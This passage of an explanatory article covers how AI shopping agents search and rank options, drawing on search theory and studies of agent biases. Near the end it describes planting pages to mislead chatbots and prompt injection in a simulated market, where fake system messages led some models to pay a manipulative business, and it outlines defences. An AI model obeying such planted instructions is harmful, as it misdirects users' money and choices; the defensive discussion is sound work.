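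METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and a result that software can score. An agent looking for a quiet restaurant has no precise definition of quiet and no automatic way to confirm that it chose well. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

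A long search doesn't necessarily need a long time horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, ringing 300 restaurants for three minutes each is a three-minute task done 300 times, even though it would take a person 15 hours. A failed call spoils only that restaurant's entry. The horizon matters more for steps that depend on earlier ones, such as combining the answers and making the booking.

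Companies' own records of agents' work show lower success rates than METR's tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

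The longer assignments take about twice as long, so Ord's formula predicts success rates on them of 5% for March and 21% (0.46²) for October. The agents did better than that in both months, which again suggests that success falls more slowly with length than the formula implies. The comparison is rough, because researchers choose what to delegate and may keep the hardest long assignments for themselves. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegated could explain part of the improvement since March.

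Naam uses data of this kind to estimate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. He calculates that forecasts based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, also found a gap between models' test scores and their performance at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

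All of these figures come from technical or office work, and restaurant calls may be easier or harder. If the nine-minute horizon applied to them, Ord's formula would give a 93% success rate on a three-minute call, so about 22 of 300 calls would go wrong. The true number of failures could well be higher, since the formula overestimated Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on short tasks.

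## How many restaurants are worth checking

Each extra restaurant gives the agent another chance to find a better one, but the chance shrinks as the search goes on. The tenth restaurant has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the 300th has a one in 300 chance. A new best found late in the search also tends to be only slightly better than the previous best.

Suppose restaurant quality follows a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with an average of 5 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of restaurants score between 4 and 6. If the agent can measure quality exactly, the best of ten restaurants scores 6.54 on average, and the best of 300 scores 7.88. Checking 30 restaurants instead of ten raises the average best score by half a point, or 0.025 per extra restaurant, while checking 300 instead of 100 raises it by 0.37, or about 0.002 per extra restaurant.

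The gain depends on how common outstanding restaurants are. The table gives the average quality of the best restaurant found, in standard deviations above the mean, for three distributions:

| Distribution of quality | Best of 10 | Best of 30 | Best of 100 | Best of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all scores between two limits equally common) | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.70 | 1.72 |
| Normal | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 2.88 |
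| Exponential (mostly ordinary, a few outstanding) | 1.93 | 2.99 | 4.19 | 5.28 |

If restaurant quality is uniformly distributed, the best of 30 is already close to the upper limit, and enquiring at another 270 adds little. If it is exponentially distributed, going from 100 to 300 improves the best option found as much, on average, as going from 10 to 30, but takes ten times as many additional enquiries.

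These figures count only restaurants that meet the hard requirements. In the dinner for six, just three of the 300 do, so most of the gain from a wide search comes from finding any of them. An agent that checks ten restaurants at random has about a 10% chance of finding one. Checking 100 raises the chance to 70%, and checking all 300 makes it certain. With an easier request that 60 restaurants could meet, checking ten would find two on average. The best of two is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.32 for the best of 60.

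### Stigler and the cost of one more quote

Economists have studied this problem since 1961, when Stigler's *The Economics of Information* analyzed how many sellers a buyer should approach before buying. In its simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average, one who asks two pays $2.25, and one who asks three pays about $2.13. The buyer should keep asking until the expected saving from one more quote falls to the cost of getting it. The saving is larger when prices vary more and when the buyer is spending more.

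Stigler also gives the prices that 27 Chicago dealers quoted for an identical Chevrolet in February 1959. They ranged from $2,350 to $2,515, with a standard deviation of $42. If such prices are normally distributed, a second quote saves $24 on average, a fifth saves $5.60 and a tenth saves $2.30. A buyer who loses $5 worth of time per visit should therefore stop after five dealers. If an agent could get each quote for ten cents, it should ask all 27 dealers, since even the last quote would save about 70 cents.

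In practice, the savings probably shrink faster than that. Stigler expected most prices to be skewed because a seller has a minimum price but no maximum. A search for the cheapest dinner soon gets close to the minimum, whereas a search for the best cooking may keep finding better restaurants for longer.

He also pointed out that buyers can pool what they learn. If two buyers share their findings, each has the answers from every seller that either of them asked. A company that runs agents for many users could do the same with facts that stay true for months, such as whether a kitchen has a separate fryer, so that one phone call serves several diners.

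### Which restaurant to check next

Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many quotes to get, so a bargain from the first seller doesn't end the search. The buyer also has no reason to ask one seller before another. An agent usually has some information about each restaurant, such as a star rating, before it enquires, and it can change its plan as answers come in.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best strategy for this kind of search. He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and an unknown reward, and let the searcher keep only the best reward found. His rule gives every closed box a number z, called its reservation price, at which the cost of opening the box equals the expected gain above z:

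c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of opening the box, x is the unknown reward inside and E means the average over the possible values of x. Someone who already has an option worth exactly z would break even, on average, by opening the box. The searcher opens boxes from highest z to lowest and stops when the best reward found is higher than the z of every box still closed.

Take three restaurants, and suppose that each enquiry costs the user £2 worth of time. The values are what the evening would be worth to the user beyond the price of the meal:

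| Restaurant | Possible values | Average | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bistro | £50 or £30, equally likely | £40 | £46 |
| Brasserie | £60 or £20, equally likely | £40 | £56 |
| New opening | £100 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing | £20 | £90 |

For the new opening, 0.2 × (100 − z) = 2, so z = £90. The agent checks the new opening first and stops if it is worth £100. If not, the agent checks the brasserie and stops if that is worth £60. Otherwise it also checks the bistro, then picks the better of the two. This finds a restaurant as good as checking all three would, but costs £4.40 on average instead of £6.

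The new opening comes first even though it has the lowest average value. If it turns out to be bad, the user doesn't have to eat there and loses only the £2 enquiry. An uncertain restaurant is therefore a good one to ask about if it might be excellent. In Weitzman's example, a company chooses between two research projects. One is cheaper, faster and better on average, but the company should still start with the other, which has a small chance of a very large saving. Doing so raises the expected value slightly, from 55.9 to 56.3.

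The formula is simpler when a restaurant only has to meet the hard requirements. If every suitable restaurant is worth R to the user and the chance that a given one is suitable is p, then z = R − c/p. Suppose R is £100 and p is 1%, as in the dinner for six. For an agent that pays 10p a call, z is £90, so ringing is clearly worthwhile. For a person whose calls cost £2 each, z is −£100, so ringing restaurants at random isn't worth it. The agent should start with the restaurants that have the highest chance of success per pound, such as those that publish a detailed allergy policy.

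### When enquiries cost almost nothing

The rule is simpler still for a list of restaurants that look alike in advance, since they all have the same z. The agent keeps going until it finds one better than that. Suppose quality is normally distributed and a restaurant one standard deviation better is worth £10 a head, or £60 for the table. The number of restaurants worth checking then depends on the cost of an enquiry:

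| Cost of one enquiry | z, in standard deviations above the mean | Average number checked, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| £2, for a person's phone call | 1.4 | 13 |
| 10p, for an automated call | 2.6 | 150 |
| 0.1p, for a lookup on a booking platform | 3.8 | 297 |

An agent should check nearly all the restaurants if each lookup costs a fraction of a penny, but it should often stop about halfway if each costs 10p.

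These costs are only the user's. If three minutes of a waiter's time costs 75p and the agent counts that too, it should stop after about 28 calls on average. Sellers' costs can also affect the buyer directly. Miao, an economist at the University of South Carolina, modelled markets in which sellers have to spend money to work out a quote. He found that asking only two sellers can be the buyer's best choice even when asking is free. Telling a caller whether a table is available takes little work, but a restaurant asked to price a special menu for six might not bother if it knew that 299 others had received the same request.

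Weitzman warned that his rule doesn't extend easily to other situations. It assumes that the searcher opens one box at a time, learns nothing about one box from another, and can always go back to an earlier option. An agent making 30 calls at once has already placed the other 29 when the first good answer arrives, and a table that was free at the start may be taken by the end of the search.

The rule also assumes that the searcher can't take a box without opening it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops that assumption and shows that the searcher may then open boxes in a different order and stop at a different point. A user could book a familiar restaurant without checking it, which saves effort but risks disappointment. If someone in the party has a nut allergy, booking an unfamiliar restaurant without checking it would be reckless.

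### Why the top choice disappoints

All these calculations assume that an enquiry reveals a restaurant's true quality, but the agent has only an estimate based on reviews, menus and phone calls, which may be too high or too low. When it picks the restaurant with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overrated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are right on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) suggests everyday examples, such as second dates that are less exciting than first ones.

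If quality is measured in standard deviations from the mean, true quality has a variance of 1. If the error in each estimate is independent of quality and also has a variance of 1, the estimates have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 300 estimates is on average 2.88 of these larger standard deviations above the mean, which equals 2.88 × √2 = 4.07 standard deviations of true quality.

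Half the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between restaurants and half from error, so on average half of a restaurant's apparent lead over the mean is real. The top choice looks 4.07 standard deviations better than the mean but is only 2.04 above it. An agent that could measure quality exactly would do just as well by checking 30 restaurants.

| Restaurants checked | True quality of the best, measured exactly | Estimated quality of the top choice | True quality of the top choice |
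|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 4.07 | 2.04 |

Searching 300 restaurants instead of ten still leads to a better dinner, since the true quality of the chosen restaurant rises from 1.09 to 2.04. But the gap between its estimated and true quality grows by the same amount, so a user who trusts the estimates is more disappointed after the wider search.

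Better estimates can help more than a longer list. If the agent gets a second, independent estimate of each of the 300 restaurants and averages the two, the top choice rises from 2.04 to 2.35. Adding 600 restaurants with one estimate each raises it to only 2.27. The second estimate has to come from a different source, such as other reviewers.

The curse is weaker when one option really is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, using estimates with a standard error of 1. If the three options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When their true values are one unit apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three units apart, the shortfall is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007)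 reports that a fault in the original simulation had made the shortfall look too small, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for options one unit apart.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. In practice, this means moving every estimate towards the mean, and moving it further if it rests on little evidence. For a star rating, the corrected value is:

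corrected rating = (n × rating + k × mean) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of people who rated the restaurant, and the constant k is the variance among diners' ratings of one restaurant divided by the variance in true quality between restaurants. If diners' ratings have a standard deviation of 1 star and restaurants' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.25 stars, k is 1² ÷ 0.25² = 16, so the formula treats every restaurant as though it had 16 extra ratings at the mean.

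Suppose the mean is 4.2 stars. A restaurant rated 5.0 by four people falls to (4 × 5.0 + 16 × 4.2) ÷ 20 = 4.36, while one rated 4.6 by 900 people falls only to 4.59 and ranks higher. The first restaurant would need about 16 ratings, all five stars, to rank above the second.

Shrinking estimates toward the mean changes their order only when some are more reliable than others. If all 300 are equally noisy, shrinking halves every restaurant's distance from the mean, and the same one stays on top. Shrinking still helps the user judge what to expect, which matters when they are choosing between the recommended restaurant and one they already know.

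The correction can go wrong if the mean is a poor guide to a particular restaurant. A new place from an excellent chef would start at 4.2 like any other, and an agent that relied on ratings would overlook it until enough people had reviewed it. Weitzman's rule helps here. A restaurant with four perfect ratings might be outstanding, so the agent should ask about it early, but not book it on the strength of those ratings.

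Companies face the same problem when they test many changes to a website and launch the ones that seem to work best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the measured benefits of the launched changes are often too high, and uses shrinkage to correct them.

### Microsoft's simulated market

Search theory assumes that the agent follows its rule. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested what agents actually do when they have more options. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others respond on behalf of businesses. A shopping agent can search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay.

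The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one had 33 and 99. All the customers and businesses were invented. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features. For example, one asked for a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The search results gave only names and descriptions, so an agent generally had to ask a restaurant about its features.

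An order satisfied a customer only if it included everything requested. The researchers valued a satisfied request at twice the average price of the items and subtracted what the agent paid. If flautas cost $11 on average, buying them for $10 scores $12 at a restaurant with both requested features, but minus $10 at one without live music. The total over all customers measured how well the market worked.

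GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries and look through the results. Even then, the leading commercial models did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the features.

Longer lists of results made the agents' choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut the total value by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-5 and 4.3% for GPT-4o, the smallest drop of any model. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model can do.

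Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, no matter how many they could see. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, messaged all of them but did no better. An agent with access to 300 restaurants may therefore compare only some of them, as the trip-planning agents in *COMPASS* did with their options.

Bansal and colleagues offer two explanations. Some models may pick the wrong businesses to contact when the list is long. Others may start many conversations with businesses that don't suit the customer, which fills the context window and brings in poor offers early. The second explanation can apply only to models that contact many businesses, so it probably doesn't account for most of the decline. The researchers also suspect that the design of their market and their fairly simple agents contributed to the result.

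### Taking the first offer

In the same experiments, agents strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, though the advantage was 4.5-fold (60% compared with 13.3%) in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor.

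Taking the first offer can be the right choice. Under Weitzman's rule, an agent should stop as soon as an offer is better than anything it can expect to gain by continuing. The test of list order used three identical businesses, and if the test of offers did the same, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. Taking the first offer does harm when a later one is better, and the chance of finding a better one is the only reason to search widely. If agents generally took the first offer, a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food.

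The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of their position. But a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third restaurant 57.1% of the time.

A longer list also makes it more likely that one of the businesses is trying to manipulate the agent. The researchers gave some businesses descriptions that included fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent will treat it as an instruction, such as a fake system message telling agents to choose a particular restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business.

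There seems to be no direct replication of the study, but later experiments have found related behaviour. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated over how to divide resources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 Mini 21%, often before the two sides had exchanged enough information to judge them. These rates are lower than those in Microsoft's market, but dividing resources is a different task from choosing a seller. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a test of how marketing affects AI shoppers, reports a strong bias towards options that come first.

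Agents seem to compare options better when they see them all together. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between two or three hotels shown side by side, then swapped the order. Five models, all small, picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 models' choices varied with the hotels' features, although two barely responded to price and some still favoured one position.

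This suggests that an agent should enter every answer in the comparison table and choose only when the enquiries are finished or a deadline has passed. In the dinner example, if a tenth of the free tables are booked each hour, the agent would lose about one in 20 of them by waiting half an hour for the calls to finish.

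## How language models rank options and what biases the ranking

Once the agent has removed the restaurants that fail a hard requirement, it has to put the rest in order. *InsertRank* (2025), a paper on ranking documents, describes three ways for a language model to do this. The model can score each option alone, compare two at a time, or read a whole list and return it in order. An agent can also use the model only to extract facts, then let a fixed formula do the ranking. The methods differ in the mistakes they produce and in how many requests the agent has to send to the model:

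| Method | Requests for 300 restaurants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score each restaurant alone | 300 | The same score can mean different things in different requests |
| Compare every pair | 44,850 | The cost, and preferences that run in a circle |
| Compare pairs with an efficient sort | About 2,500 | One wrong result can misplace several restaurants |
| Compare pairs to find only the winner | 299 | One wrong result can eliminate the best restaurant |
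| Order overlapping batches of 20 | 29 | The order of the list affects the result |
| Extract facts and apply a formula | None, once the comparison table is full | Anything without a column counts for nothing |

Scoring each restaurant separately takes little compute, but the model can't compare it with the others. It may give two similarly lively rooms a 7 and a 5 for quiet in separate requests. A written scale helps, for example one that reserves 8 for rooms where six people can talk without raising their voices. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, an average of 27 restaurants share each score, so the agent also needs a way to break ties.

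Comparing two restaurants side by side avoids the problem of scale, but 300 restaurants make 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs. An efficient sort needs only about 2,500 comparisons (300 × log₂ 300), because it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C. Finding just the winner takes 299 comparisons, since each one eliminates a restaurant. In a knockout tournament, the best restaurant has to win eight or nine comparisons. If the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the best restaurant wins the tournament only about 42% of the time. Running every comparison three times and taking the majority raises this to about 79%, if the mistakes are independent, and takes only 897 requests.

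Pairwise preferences can also form a cycle. Restaurant A from the earlier example scores 9 for food, 4 for quiet and 6 for price, and B scores 7, 8 and 7. Add a restaurant C with 8, 3 and 8, and suppose the model prefers the restaurant that is better on more qualities. B beats A on quiet and price, C beats B on food and price, and A beats C on food and quiet. No ranking of the three fits all these results, so the winner of a tournament depends on which two are compared first. A weighted score can't produce a cycle, because it gives each restaurant a single number. With the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C gets 6.5 and comes last, behind B and A.

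The agent can order a long list in batches. It has the model rank the last 20 restaurants, keeps the best ten, adds the next ten up the list, and repeats until it reaches the top. If the model ranks every batch correctly, the ten that remain are the ten best.

The agent rarely needs to rank all 300 restaurants, because it can first remove those that don't meet the hard requirements. If only three remain, comparing each pair in both orders takes six requests. If 60 remain, there are 1,770 pairs to compare, down from 44,850 for all 300.

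### What happens when the list is shuffled

Restaurants have no natural order, so a model should rank them the same way however the agent lists them. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, tested whether models do. They gave three small language models a user's history of films or books and a list of candidates, including at least one the user later chose. The models ranked each list 20 times, with the candidates reshuffled each time. The researchers removed all other randomness, so any change in the ranking came from the order of the list.

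They also tried three ways of reducing the effect. One was to shuffle the list three times and average the rankings. Another was to have the model pick the best item, remove it, reshuffle the rest and repeat. The third, STELLA, first measures a model's position bias and then corrects for it. These are averages for lists of 25, calculated from their results for the three models and both kinds of list:

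| Method | Requests per list | Pairs that swap order between two shuffles | Lists with a chosen item in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the list once | 1 | 18% | 37.8% |
| Average three shuffled lists | 3 | 12% | 38.1% |
| Pick one, reshuffle, repeat | 25 | 10% | 37.9% |
| STELLA | Up to 10, after a set-up stage | 45% | 40.5% |

Averaging three shuffles removed about a third of the inconsistency but found hardly any more of the items that users had chosen. A ranking can be stable and still reflect a poor estimate of what the user likes. STELLA found slightly more of the users' choices, although it returned the full list in a nearly random order. For a shortlist of three restaurants, that small gain at the top may matter more than a stable order further down.

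The test also roughly measures how often preferences conflict. Bito and colleagues looked for the single order that best fitted all 20 rankings of a list. Without correction, even that order contradicted 10–14% of the models' pairwise preferences. Averaging three shuffles reduced this to 7–9%.

In one study, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model favoured items near the end of the list. Other models favour the beginning, so a developer has to measure position bias in a particular model before correcting for it.

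Shuffling the list once gives each restaurant the same chance of a good position, but the user's dinner still depends partly on luck. To reduce the luck, the agent has to combine the results of several orders. With three restaurants there are only six possible orders, so it can try them all. Averaging over orders takes more computing on longer lists, which makes it hard to use in large or real-time systems, according to *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026). Developers have also trained models on shuffled lists to remove the bias, but the same paper reports that this made the rankings less accurate overall.

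Letting the model reason for longer may be a simpler way to reduce position bias. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did and paid less attention to rank, but they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning. With more reasoning, the penalty for middle listings shrank in every model that showed one.

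### Eight products in a mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how a product's position, price, ratings and labels affect an agent's choice. They built a mock online shop with eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and copied eight listings of each from Amazon. They showed an agent a screenshot of the eight listings for one kind of product, in two rows of four, and told it to buy one that would suit a typical person.

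The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each kind of product. They shuffled the positions, changed the prices, star ratings and numbers of reviews, and put the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" on products at random. Random assignment let them separate the effects of position and labels from the appeal of the products themselves.

All three models studied in detail were biased towards the top row, but each chose a different position in it most often. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased model would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The study estimates that GPT-4.1 would choose the product at the top left 37% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the second product in the top row 27% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third 20% of the time. Products in the worst positions would be chosen between 3% and 6% of the time.

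Suppose a model would choose a particular product 10% of the time. The next table gives the chance after one change to its listing. The rows for price and reviews follow from the study's published estimates:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
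| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price lower by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

Advertising made the models less likely to choose a product, while the shop's endorsement made them more likely to choose it. The scarcity label had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely to choose the product.

An extra 0.1 stars increased a product's sales more than a 10% price cut did. A difference that small is a poor reason to choose one restaurant over another, since an average of 100 ratings can easily be off by 0.1 stars by chance. Position mattered even more. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same seller could raise the price by 17%.

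The models also made mistakes when one product was plainly best. In one test, eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 15% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. When one product was 1% cheaper than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 9% of the time. Sometimes a model didn't detect the difference. Other times it detected the lower price but treated it as a display error or chose the "standard" price. Code that sorts the products by price doesn't make these mistakes.

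All three models followed a stated budget every time. This suggests that they handle a strict requirement more reliably than a choice the user leaves open.

### Different models, different winners

The product a user gets can depend on which agent they use. Given the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while two other models chose it about 25% of the time. The models never chose certain brands of some products, such as staplers. If most diners used agents that favored the same few restaurants, those restaurants could get most of the bookings and others none.

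An update can have a similar effect. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the final version favoured the top. The Fitbit Versa's share of sales fell by 25 percentage points, although neither the watch nor its competitors had changed. A user who repeats a search after an update may therefore get a different recommendation even if the comparison table is the same.

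Allouah and colleagues still found the bias when they replaced the screenshots with a plain text list, which is closer to a restaurant agent's comparison table. Moving a product from last place to first made Claude Sonnet 4 about seven times as likely to choose it. The endorsement label had a larger effect than with screenshots, raising a 10% chance of selection to between 56% and 73%.

Telling the models to ignore position changed little. In the shop with screenshots, the instruction made no significant difference to the position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, though it weakened Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row. Adding that the user was price-sensitive worked much better. In the text list, GPT-4.1 no longer showed a significant preference for first place, though Claude Sonnet 4 still did. The endorsement label also lost most of its influence. By the study's estimates,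 with this addition the label would raise a 10% chance of selection to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4, 11% for GPT-4.1 and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Position and labels therefore seem to have the most influence when a model has little else to base its ranking on, so the agent has another reason to establish the user's preferences early. These biases are more likely to affect a request for "the best place" than one for the quietest room under £60.

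These models are more than a year old, and the researchers tested them without reasoning. Later results from Wadi and Ma suggest that reasoning would have reduced the effects. The agents also couldn't open a product's page or read its reviews. The effects are unlikely to be exactly the same size in a 2026 agent that phones restaurants, but other experiments have found the same kinds of bias.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the order of the options shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points, ratings by 5 and price by just over 9. Some agents' choices shifted by more than 90 points. Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper of two options by 93 points, which would suit a user who wants the cheapest meal but not one who cares most about the quality of the food.

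### Descriptions written for agents

Sellers can exploit these tendencies without lying. Allouah and colleagues picked one product of each kind at random and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title. They gave the model the shop page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent anything. They then ran the same 200 shopping trips with the old title and with the new one.

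Rewriting a product's title raised its share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three-quarters of cases the change was not significant, but a few gains were very large. A desk mat whose new title mentioned its large size, material and non-slip surface earlier gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, but only about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and an insignificant 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller's title was rewritten at a time, so the gains might be smaller if every seller rewrote theirs.

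*A Cue's Hidden Price* puts a monetary value on sales phrases. The researchers showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For headphones, a recommendation by audio experts offset a 19.8% higher price with GPT-4o, but only a 1.6% higher price with Claude Sonnet. A claim that more than 10,000 customers had bought the product offset a price increase of 12.9% with GPT-4o and 1.8% with Claude Sonnet. A warning that few were left offset an increase of 2% or less with every model.

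If the same effect applied to restaurant listings, a line saying that experts recommend the restaurant could lead GPT-4o to accept a price nearly £12 higher on a £60 dinner. The claim might be true and useful, but the agent can't tell from that line alone.

By the same method, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the models most sensitive to price, and 14% for GPT-4o mini. Position seems to matter less here than in the mock shop, where the page had eight products instead of two and the models had many more differences to compare.

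An agent can limit the effect of sales language by extracting facts from descriptions before it ranks anything. It would put "large" and "non-slip" into columns for size and surface, regardless of their order in the title, and leave out "best-selling" unless it could confirm the claim. This works only if the extraction is neutral. If the model gives a restaurant 9 for quiet because its advertising says "an oasis of calm", the sales language still affects the ranking. The comparison table should already record the sentence that supports each score, so the user or a second model can catch this.

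### Fake reviews and planted pages

Restaurants can also fake their ratings. In 2017 a London restaurant that didn't exist reached the top of TripAdvisor's ranking with the help of fake reviews. The correction for small numbers of ratings gives little protection against this because it accounts for chance but not dishonesty. In the earlier example, 16 fake ratings would defeat it.

Checking a restaurant through several channels is a better defence. If the restaurant is fake, an agent that tries to book a table, phones the kitchen to ask about its fryers and looks for a hygiene inspection should notice that it can't confirm the restaurant exists. A real restaurant that has bought good reviews is harder to detect. The agent could compare reviews on several sites and give more weight to those that describe particular dishes or the noise, but other language models can now write those details.

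People can also plant whole web pages for chatbots to find. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain used his own website to publish an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. His article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how the trick took him 20 minutes and led ChatGPT and Google's AI to tell people that he was the best. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this subject, so a single page could easily dominate the results.

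General restaurant searches are far more competitive, but a search for a quiet restaurant with a nut-free kitchen in one district of a city may return only two or three pages. A restaurant could write one of those pages and rank itself first. An agent should treat a page that ranks restaurants as an opinion, check who published it, and use it at most to find candidates. Two pages that repeat the same claim in similar words may have a single origin and should count as one source.

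Planting pages may benefit no seller if every seller does it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites research in which planted pages made working search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers planted pages, the assistants recommended all the products less often. Each seller still had a reason to continue, because stopping alone would have put it at a disadvantage.

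### Instructions hidden in a page

Prompt injection goes further than text that makes an option look good, because the planted text contains instructions for the agent. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a restaurant's page as one stream of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information. In Microsoft's simulated market, models differed widely in how well they resisted prompt injection.

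An agent that compares more restaurants is more likely to read a page containing instructions aimed at it. If one page in 200 contains such text, an agent that reads five pages has about a 2.5% chance of encountering it, while one that reads 300 has a 78% chance. The text can also arrive through the agent's tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tool servers that deliver advertisements to agents, and any channel that carries a seller's words to the model could also carry instructions.

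Choosing a model that resists manipulation helps, but a developer can also limit what a successful attack achieves. A sub-agent that reads one restaurant's page should be unable to book or pay, and should return only the ten facts in their fixed formats. The table then has no field for a hidden instruction to choose that restaurant. The sub-agent might still record a false price or a false "separate pans and fryer", but the damage is limited to one row, which the agent can check by phone before it books.

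The Paypers reports that a separate security agent compares Muse's actions with the permissions the user has granted, and that Muse can't buy anything or send an email without the user's approval. These checks could stop an unauthorised payment, but they would not necessarily stop a planted page from influencing which restaurant Muse recommends, because the user has permitted it to recommend restaurants.

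### What the provider stands to gain

The company that runs the agent may also have an interest in which restaurant comes first. It can favour a restaurant through its choice of partners, the data it pays for, the advertising it sells or the way it trains its model.

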